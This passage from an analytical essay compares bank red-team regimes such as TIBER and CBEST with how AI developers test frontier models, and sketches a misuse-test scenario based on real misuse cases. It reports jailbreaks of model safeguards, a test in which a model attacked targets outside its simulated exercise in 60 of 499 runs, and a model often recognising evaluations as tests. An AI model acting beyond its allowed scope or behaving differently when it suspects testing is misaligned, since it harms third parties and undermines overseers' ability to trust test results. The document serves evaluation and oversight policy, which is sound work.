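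DNB's test team has only nine people, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars. The DNB official considers this workable because the team cooperates closely with experts at the institutions. During its pilot round, DNB decided to organise the general research on threats to the financial sector centrally. According to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, this reduced the cost for individual institutions and made the tests more consistent.

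*TIBER*, by the consultancy PwC, is more critical of the procedure. It describes "significant overhead" from the formalities and interactions of a regulated test, and notes that testers have less freedom than in a standard red team exercise. Both follow from rules that keep the test safe and let other countries recognise it. They also mean that a bank could probably buy a less formal test for less money, but without the authority's oversight.

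The procedure has also grown longer. The Dutch pilot tests took six to nine months each, while a compulsory test can now take well over a year. For organisations that don't need the full version, DNB offers Advanced Red Teaming, a modular test whose scope and frequency depend on how mature the organisation's security is.

### Why regulators keep testing

A test can show that a particular route of attack is open even without a control group. If Aldermark's testers alter a payment record after one phone call to the help desk, the bank knows that this can happen and roughly how. It doesn't know how likely a criminal is to try the same thing or how many other routes exist, but it has a fault to repair and a good argument for funding the repair.

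Tests also check what firms believe about themselves. Danmarks Nationalbank's *The threat landscape requires continuous efforts to strengthen cyber resilience* used a survey to assess Denmark's financial infrastructure, and the answers indicated a high level of resilience with room for improvement in several areas. The firms in the latest CBEST round rated their own handling of threat intelligence above their targets in every category. These ratings may be accurate, since a firm can be good at studying attackers while its help desk gives out passwords. But a survey is unlikely to uncover that problem if management doesn't know about it.

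Officials who have seen the results believe the tests help. Denmark began its TIBER tests in January 2019. In *Testing with ethical hackers continues in the financial sector* (2021), Danmarks Nationalbank said the tests would continue because of its "good experiences" with them. At the Eurofi seminar five years later, an official describing the Danish programme said that attacks on live systems gave insights that traditional tests could not. The official thought the tests had improved resilience across the sector, partly by helping senior managers understand what was at stake. The official also suggested extending compulsory tests to other critical industries.

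The evidence from the Dutch programme is similar. All the institutions that the Netherlands classes as critical to its financial system took a test, and the authorities then decided that all of them should take a second. Hielkema and Kleijmeer cite the institutions' continued willingness to spend money and time on the programme as a sign of its value.

These judgements deserve some weight, because the officials have read reports that nobody else can see. But most come from people who run the programmes, and none is backed by figures. It seems safe to conclude that the tests find real weaknesses that banks had missed or left open. It is reasonable, but unproven, to claim that the tests make the whole financial system more secure.

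### Preparing banks for attackers with frontier AI

Financial authorities now expect attackers to change faster than they did when CBEST began. At the Eurofi seminar, an industry speaker said that attacks that once took weeks to prepare now take days, and that attackers increasingly use AI to find and exploit flaws in other companies' software.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. On 28 August 2026, he warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as Muncaster reported in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Bailey was particularly concerned about the few technology suppliers on which much of the financial system depends,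 because an attack on one of them could disrupt many firms at once. He urged firms to fix flaws faster and to make sure they could restore critical systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines.

The Bank of England said in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that it will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The plan follows a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, in which 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

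Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* contrasts stress tests, which are built around a scenario, with red team tests like TIBER and CBEST, which simulate attacks on live systems. In *Cyberstresstest* (2024), the Danish financial regulator describes its own stress test, modelled on the British one, as a way to investigate how well institutions would manage extensive, long-lasting IT failures. The 2027 stress test will cover how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. A bank with weak defences against the initial break-in could still do well if it recovers quickly.

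That emphasis on recovery makes sense if AI shortens the time between a break-in and serious damage, since defenders will then have less chance to intervene. A stress test can also cover many firms at once, whereas a red team test covers one bank and may not be repeated for three years. The Danish FSA's *Strengthened Preparedness for Cyber-attacks* (2026) gives a similar reason for a joint stress test that Denmark's authorities ran with major financial firms, as the regulator considers some disruption unavoidable and wants the sector to be ready to manage it.

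The Bank is also updating CBEST itself to reflect what attackers can now do. Business Quarter lists several related measures:

- In July, the Bank launched a forum where financial firms with access to advanced AI models share information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.
- An exercise in December will examine how financial authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at the same time.
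- The Bank and its fellow regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance about cyber risk. It explains how existing rules apply and adds no new ones.

Of these British plans, only CBEST involves a simulated attack on a bank's live systems, and none tests an AI model. The regulators want to know whether a bank could withstand or recover from an attacker who uses AI, and they assume the attacker has access to a capable model. Even if every British bank did well in 2027, the regulators still wouldn't know which models would help a criminal plan the attack, or whether the models' developers would notice.

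## Who controls the testing of frontier models, and what would separate roles change?

Outsiders learn about such questions mostly from tests that AI developers arrange. Before releasing a model, a developer tests it, invites some other organisations to test it, and publishes a "system card", a long report on what the model can do and how the developer has tried to make it safe. The invited testers include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-profit evaluators such as METR, and security firms working under contract.

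In a TIBER test, the bank shares control with two outside firms and a public authority, whereas an AI developer keeps nearly all control over the testing of its model. The developer decides who tests the model, for how long and with what access, and what to do about the results. It often approves what the testers publish, too.

### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about which dangers to test, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024). These teams have seen the early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. They then recruit testers to suit those priorities, choose which version of the model to give them, and write their instructions. Outside testers can widen the scope once they begin, and some get open-ended instructions.

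CSET points out that a developer's predictions about its model influence who joins the red team, which scenarios the team tries, and what the developer does afterwards. If nobody at the company has thought of a danger, the team may include no one qualified to look for it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its terms for outside assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in cash or in credit for using its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts.

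Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this account, an assessor needs written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is any work the assessor produced by using one. In one excerpt, the terms of the contract are confidential too.

In a note on independence in its GPT-5 report, METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR added that this was not true of any other report on its website, so the terms evidently vary between engagements. Readers can't tell what OpenAI would have refused to approve, although the approval requirement doesn't mean that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions.

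A TIBER report is even more secret, since the public never sees it. But the test manager does see it, so the bank can't hide an embarrassing finding by refusing permission to publish it.

### Three releases in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside testers included AISI, the evaluation group Apollo Research, the security firm Irregular, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Gray Swan, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model. Four private firms, which OpenAI doesn't name, tried to jailbreak the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say which of these testers it paid.

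Some of them designed their own tests. AISI built one that placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by mistake. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules were more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI published both figures, so unwelcome findings can become public under the present system.

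OpenAI controlled most of the rest. It wrote the threat models, which describe who might misuse Astra and how. For biology, these include three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and OpenAI showed the scenarios to selected outsiders for comment. It gave Apollo three days with the model, including two with access to the model's reasoning. An internal advisory group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch.

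OpenAI also decided what counted as a successful jailbreak. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit while leaving the model capable enough to do the harmful task well. None of the four firms found one that met these criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has since taken measures against them. Its internal testers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They also used about 200,000 hours of computing time on A100-class chips for one part of the work. The outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked them, which ordinary customers can't, but they apparently had less access than OpenAI's staff. It is unclear whether they found less because they had less access or less computing power, or because OpenAI counted the results differently.

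OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, is a simpler case. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many harmful requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its other outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI couldn't run the tests needed to check the final version, but OpenAI was entitled to release the model anyway and did so.

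Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to its system card, they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is more permissive in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. Kelly (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, although similar American organisations did get access.

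By November AISI was involved again. The next system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, includes AISI's testing and a report by METR. Mowshowitz writes that at the end of the process the scores go up a little, "then Anthropic decides if this crosses a new threshold". He thinks most of these decisions are good.

A developer can also decide against a release. In April, Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. This was a cautious decision, but Anthropic could equally have chosen to make the model generally available.

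| Decision | Compulsory TIBER test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Public authority | OpenAI |
| Who attacks | Bank, after the authority checks the firm | OpenAI chooses its contractors and grants access to others |
| Who pays | Bank | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
| Threat scenarios | Outside firm proposes, bank selects | OpenAI writes them, with outside comments |
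| Approval of the scope and plan | Bank and authority | OpenAI, though some testers design their own tests |
| Power to invalidate the test | Public authority | No outside body |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing | System card and any reports by testers that OpenAI approves |
| What happens next | Bank plans repairs, and supervisors review them | OpenAI's leadership decides on release |

### The missing scenario writer and test manager

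TIBER has two roles with no real equivalent in the Astra test. One is the threat intelligence provider, which proposes the scenarios. OpenAI does consult outsiders. To prepare for future models with more dangerous biological abilities, it held a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped improve its threat models. But OpenAI could ignore their advice. A bank can also reject some of its provider's scenarios, but the test manager sees the full list and can ask why.

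The other role is the test manager. In the GPT-5.5 test, AISI broke the safeguards, OpenAI changed them, and AISI couldn't check the new version. A public official with a test manager's powers could have treated the test as unfinished and withheld the attestation until somebody independent had checked the changes. An attestation isn't a licence, so OpenAI might still have released the model, but customers and governments would have known that the test was incomplete.

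The official could also have seen evidence that the public can't. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish the full report, but it leaves outsiders with only the developer's summary. The Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, has compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were but did not test the models, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A test manager could compare the developer's summary with the evidence behind it.

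### Staying on a developer's good side

Outside testers generally depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this dependence caused many of the testers' practical complaints. Some now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share one connection with capped usage.

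This dependence could lead a tester to accept poor conditions, choose milder words, or avoid a topic that the developer dislikes. The evidence for the first is good, because testers themselves report the poor conditions, but the evidence for the other two is weaker. In the Astra card, Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had little time and Astra often identified the scenarios as possible tests. A tester afraid of OpenAI would probably have left out that warning.

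But the public sees only the testers who got access and the findings they could publish. An organisation that asked for better terms and lost its invitation might never appear in a system card.

A tester can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Kelly reports that Mythos 5.1 raised fears of growing protectionism among American developers. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for earlier criticism. But even a government institute with a strong technical reputation could not require a test.

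The Dutch programme also began with volunteers. But the central bank was involved in every test, so a participating bank could choose its testers but not who oversaw them.

### Would separate roles make the tests better?

A developer's funding of a test does not by itself rule out independence. Aldermark also picks and pays its attackers, and TIBER still counts as an independent test, mainly because of its minimum standards for testers, its rules on conflicts of interest, and the test manager's powers. Paying AI testers from public funds would remove one source of pressure but would do little about the others if the developer still controlled access and publication.

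Separate roles would probably help most with misuse red teaming. If the same company designs the safeguards, imagines the attackers and defines a successful attack, one mistaken assumption can affect all three. OpenAI's cyber threat model for Astra covers stolen accounts and harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts, as well as clever prompts. If an outsider wrote the scenarios, such coverage would depend less on the company's imagination.

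Choosing between familiar and new testers involves a trade-off. OpenAI likes to work with the same red-teaming firms over several launches, because they learn its policies and safeguards and improve their attacks. The Bank of England prefers a change of testers for CBEST. Familiar testers may waste less time, which matters when they have only days to test. New testers are more likely to try something the developer hasn't already fixed, and they have less repeat business to protect. A developer could use both, but somebody other than the developer should probably check that it does.

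Separate roles help less in capability evaluations, where nobody has to outwit a defender. SecureBio supplied 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and OpenAI ran them on Astra. The model got 56% right, well above the 31% that OpenAI uses as an estimate of strong expert performance. An outside body had already written the questions here. The main danger is that the developer gets less out of the model than a determined user could, for example because the model refuses to answer. OpenAI partly corrected for this by also reporting a score of 63%, which counts refusals as correct answers. For this work, an outside evaluator most needs a version of the model without refusals and enough time to get its best performance, and would gain less from a separate scenario writer.

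### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader remedy, in which independent auditors with access to confidential information would check developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against their own policies, the law and industry standards. Unlike a test of one model, an audit would cover the whole organisation, including how it protects its models from theft, uses unreleased models internally and makes safety decisions.

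The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at its risks. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
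- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors would take progressively less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A TIBER-style attack could provide some of the evidence for AAL-2. If testers misuse accounts without warning and nobody bans them, the auditor has evidence about the monitoring that doesn't depend on the company's description. The attack would provide little evidence about other parts of the audit, such as whether managers follow the company's safety policy.

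Brundage and colleagues also propose rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body would be further from each test than a TIBER test manager, who follows a single test from week to week.

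Several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo, which could gain business and influence from such a system. This is a reason to take the objections seriously, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

The most serious objection is that there aren't enough qualified people. An auditor may need to understand AI evaluation, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and many people with those skills already work for developers. The paper responds that organisations can subcontract or form consortia, so that no single auditor needs every skill. This would help, though the waiting periods the paper also proposes would keep some experts out for a time. Oversight alone needs fewer people, as the Dutch central bank's small test team shows, but a similar office for AI would still need staff who could tell a good test from a poor one.

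Developers may also object that every additional auditor could leak a model's secrets or instructions for misuse. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under strict terms. The most sensitive information could go only to some of the audit team, on the company's premises, and the public could get a redacted report. OpenAI already shares its biological scenarios with a few trusted outsiders, so limited sharing is possible. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. This is less convincing for now, because the auditor would have to trust the summary.

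Cost is a problem too. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a responsible, harder version of one hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. The paper recommends automating audits where possible and funding research to make the higher levels affordable. It also suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would give developers a commercial reason to pay for them. Even so, few evaluators could match the computing power that OpenAI used on Astra's safeguards unless a developer or a government supplied it.

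### A learning exercise or a release decision

TIBER and AI testing also differ in purpose. TIBER is a learning exercise, partly separate from supervision. Supervisors later see the results, so the bank has something to lose, but it keeps operating whatever the testers find, even if they managed to alter a payment record.

Developers often use tests of a new AI model to help decide whether to release it. A serious finding shortly before launch can delay the release while competitors sell their own models. Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to keep the test short, define failure narrowly, and treat a quick repair as sufficient. An honest tester also knows that a bad result may be expensive for the company that decides whether to invite it back.

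It also changes how people treat help for the testers. A bank can agree to a leg-up fairly easily, because a captured flag doesn't count as a failed test. In a release test, the developer could object that a jailbreak found with inside help doesn't show what ordinary users could do. But the same help makes a negative result more convincing, because a stranger will probably struggle to break safeguards that well-informed testers couldn't. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the access it gave its testers. Somebody needs to settle before the test begins how much help the testers will get and how that help will affect the interpretation of the results. Otherwise, the developer can emphasise whichever point suits the outcome.

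Separating AI testing entirely from release decisions would be a mistake. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 mattered partly because OpenAI could still strengthen the safeguards before launch. Contrary to TIBER, Transformer argues that tests need more power over releases, because companies have no obligation to act on what testers find. A purely educational test is too weak if a model could cause harm that is severe and hard to reverse.

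Testing just before release also misses some risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal testing, Axios reports, so a check just before release may come too late. For misuse, much of what needs testing happens only after release, when staff review real accounts and decide whom to ban. A developer could test this in a separate exercise on the live service, with no launch date at stake, much as a bank does. The capability evaluation and the main safeguard tests would still come before release, and a test manager's power to call a test incomplete would matter most there.

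## Can threat intelligence decide what a misuse test attacks?

For some kinds of misuse, threat intelligence can decide what a test attacks. Testers can write realistic scenarios about the hackers, propagandists and scammers who use AI models, because AI developers and security agencies now publish enough about them. But the company under test holds the most detailed evidence, which covers only the people the company has caught.

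### Who misuses AI models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, makers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and individuals with a political cause. They used Anthropic's Claude models for purposes including hacking, influence operations, surveillance and fraud.

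One hacking group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents rewrote the group's malware whenever they found that security software recognised it. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters collective broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations had two undergraduates among its operators. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it.

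Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers hacking more broadly, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Of the account holders, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but this was the strongest sign of a dangerous attacker. Their risk scores averaged 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole set. The score combines how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed.

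So testers would concentrate on writing malware if they wanted to model the most common misuse, and on live break-ins if they wanted to model the most dangerous. Either way, they would need more than a chat window, because 80% of the account holders misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The influence operations are harder to judge, because a campaign can be serious even if the model contributed little to it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases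 OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and that much of what it published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

Google's threat analysts study activity on Gemini, its own model, and learn from Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies recover from break-ins. In May 2026, Google reported the first attacker it had found using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Zero-day exploits use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use this one widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*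 (2026) was describing a shift to autonomous attacks.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees the attacks from the victims' side. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The attackers mostly gain speed, persistence and lower costs.

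In a misuse test based on this evidence, testers would use somebody else's account, run agents for days, and target familiar weaknesses, instead of searching for one clever prompt.

### From 12,000 incidents to 50 tests

The fullest published method for turning such evidence into tests comes from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) proposes measuring AI's effect on hacking much as inflation is measured by economists, who track the price of a fixed basket of goods. The paper's basket is a set of typical attacks, and the aim is to measure how much cheaper AI would make them.

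To select the attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, Mandiant's accounts of real break-ins, and a public database of major incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They chose seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of abusing flaws in websites.

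Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages where an attacker has to spend the most. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance (studying the target) and weaponisation (preparing the malicious code) to the final theft or damage. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, assuming that a Google security specialist of average skill did the work without AI. Each expert estimated the days of labour and other expenses for every stage of two attacks, and a colleague reviewed each estimate or made an independent one. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

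Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19%. Installation, in which the attacker plants software to maintain access, accounted for about 3%. If AI halved the cost of weaponisation, an average attack would become about 18% cheaper, but halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore start with weaponisation.

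Finally, the team chose 50 hacking exercises that tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The exercises came from the unpublished library of a company called Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. In each one, the model had up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text.

DeepMind ran the exercises on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50. It solved two trivial exercises, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws in software, with about 6%. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on a plan that didn't work. Rodriguez and colleagues judged it could not give attackers any breakthrough capability. They also thought other evaluators paid too little attention to evasion, the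 model's strongest area.

Those scores are now out of date. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted flaws. The conditions favoured the models, though, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. The NCSC nevertheless called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

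DeepMind's method has held up better than its scores, but it has weaknesses. The seven types of attack are fairly standard categories, so it is hard to tell how much the 12,000 records influenced the choice. The exercises already existed, so the intelligence helped select tests but not design them. The cost estimates assume a Google specialist, but someone with less skill may get stuck at a stage that a specialist can complete cheaply. The published results are mainly success rates, which indicate where AI might save an attacker money, but nobody measured the saving.

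The account data gives some support to the finding about weaponisation. Developing tools was the most expensive stage in DeepMind's estimates and the most common use of Claude among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Attackers seem to ask for help where the work is hardest, although requests to write malware may also be easier to spot than other requests.

DeepMind's exercises measure only capability. A misuse test also has to cover the safeguards, so it needs a scenario with an attacker in it.

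### A scenario from a real case

In spring 2026, Anthropic found a French-speaking activist using Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist seems to have worked alone. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's programs use a model at the customer's expense, so its traffic blended in with that of the keys' real owners. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one platform for managing political campaigns, and also built a search engine for exposing individuals.

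Suppose a threat intelligence provider uses this case to write a TIBER-style scenario for Tarnwick, an invented AI developer.

| Part of the scenario | Published case | Test of Tarnwick |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One activist | One tester playing an activist |
| Motive | To expose political opponents | To expose supporters of an invented party |
| Resources | Stolen keys, AI agents, one month | Keys to test accounts, AI agents, one month |
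| Goal | Records of people's political opinions | Invented records on an isolated network |
| Flag | None, since the attack was real | A marked file of supporters, copied with Tarnwick's model doing the main technical work |
| Permitted help | None | The first key, and a replacement if Tarnwick blocks it early |

The flag needs more thought than Aldermark's did. A skilled tester could probably copy the file without any AI, and that would not test Tarnwick's safeguards. The flag therefore counts only if the test records show that the model did the work. A second tester could attempt the task with an open model. If the open model works just as well, Tarnwick's safeguards would do little to protect the victim from this attacker, even if they blocked every request.

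It would also be useful to record how long the tester can keep going before somebody suspends the key. The real campaign lasted a month, which is a rough benchmark, so Tarnwick's staff would be doing much better if they acted on the third day. If they never act, they have a specific fault to look for. The filters may have passed each request because it looked harmless on its own, or an alarm may have gone off and a reviewer assumed that the customer was testing its own systems.

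The testers would receive the key as a leg-up, because stealing one from a real customer would break the law and harm someone who never agreed to the test. Tarnwick's control team would open a few accounts in the names of invented businesses, use them normally for some weeks, and then hand over their keys. The test wouldn't measure how hard it is to steal a key, but the published cases already show that attackers can steal keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks.

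Other help would spoil the result. The control team should not exempt the accounts from monitoring or tell the tester which requests set off the filters, since either would be like a bank switching off its alarms.

The tester shouldn't follow the activist's campaign too closely either, because Tarnwick's staff can read Anthropic's report. As in a bank test, the threat intelligence provider can combine methods from several groups. OpenAI, for example, has found attackers using different companies' models at different points in an operation. The tester could use a rival's model to plan the break-in and give Tarnwick's model only a few innocent-looking tasks. Tarnwick would first need the approvals and safety checks of a full test.

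### What the intelligence adds

The clearest gain is realism. Good developers, such as OpenAI, already plan for stolen accounts and split-up tasks, but the activist's case also tests how people and systems work together over several weeks, which testers can't learn much about by trying prompts for three days. Someone has to notice that a small business is behaving oddly, decide whether to cut off a paying customer, and recognise the same attacker when a new key appears.

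Intelligence also helps testers choose which misuse to test, since an outside firm may have only a few days with a model that could assist thousands of different crimes. Past misuse can narrow the list, and the bottleneck analysis can narrow it further to the tasks where help would save an attacker the most. I would also compare the model with open models, because the attackers the NCSC describes already use them. A scenario deserves priority if a frontier model would give the attacker help that an open model can't.

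The developer would also find it harder to keep an awkward scenario out of the test. If Tarnwick rejected the activist scenario, a test manager could ask why an attack that had worked on a competitor wasn't worth trying. If the scenario was tested and the attack succeeded, Tarnwick couldn't dismiss it as far-fetched.

All this is plausible but unproven. Nobody seems to have compared misuse tests scoped by threat intelligence with tests where skilled people tried whatever they liked, and the unscoped tests might well find more flaws.

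Intelligence can also go out of date before the test is over. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes that summer. Two months later, the NCSC was warning of a marked rise that had begun in September. In a TIBER test, the intelligence provider finishes its report at least 14 weeks before the end of the attack. A provider that finished in mid-September would have missed the change, so a misuse test would need at least one intelligence update along the way.

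The catalogues that analysts use have a similar problem. In Guru and colleagues' data, the most dangerous attacker was a suspected state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers. It stood out for how it linked them through an AI agent, and MITRE ATT&CK had no category for that. A provider that gave testers only a list of techniques would leave out what made this group most dangerous.

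### The developer holds the best evidence

Aldermark's threat intelligence provider could learn a lot from outside the bank, and the bank's own information supplemented that. For misuse of AI, the developer's own information matters more than what outsiders can learn. An outside firm can find stolen keys for sale, examine hacking software that uses AI, and talk to victims. But only the developer has records of what an attacker asked the model to do, which requests the model refused, and how the attacker reworded them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the company's ways of finding misuse, and an outsider can use only some of these. DeepMind's researchers had 12,000 incidents to work with because Google's own analysts had catalogued them.

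A fully external provider would therefore write worse scenarios. But a developer that writes the scenarios alone can favour attackers it already knows how to stop, perhaps without meaning to.

As a compromise, the provider's analysts could work with the records on the developer's premises and see anonymised case summaries instead of customers' conversations. Guru and colleagues worked in roughly this way, extracting each attacker's methods from a summary of the account's activity and anonymising the data. The provider should choose which cases to examine, or take a random sample, because otherwise the developer would decide what to leave out. The test manager could check how the provider made its selection.

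The analysts would learn how the developer had caught earlier attackers, which a real attacker wouldn't know. This makes TIBER's separation of analysts from testers more important here than at a bank. The testers should receive a description of the attacker and the goal, but not of how the developer detected the original attacker.

An independent provider could even know more than any one developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and not always to one AI model. In the Russian influence campaign, OpenAI mostly saw the paperwork. If another company's model wrote the propaganda, that company may have seen the articles without knowing who ordered them. A provider with access to both sets of records could connect the articles to whoever ordered them. Developers already share some intelligence with industry partners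 and governments, but they would have to trust the provider with details about their customers and weaknesses, which rivals may be reluctant to do.

### The attackers nobody caught

Even a tester with complete access to the records wouldn't see misuse that the developer failed to notice. Guru and colleagues' 832 accounts all belonged to people whom Anthropic had banned and whose activity it knew in enough detail. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

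This bias is a serious problem for a test. Scenarios based on caught attackers will tend to use methods that the developer's monitoring can detect. The developer could then do well in every scenario and still miss a quieter attacker. Open models make the bias worse, because someone who runs one on their own computer leaves no trace in any developer's records.

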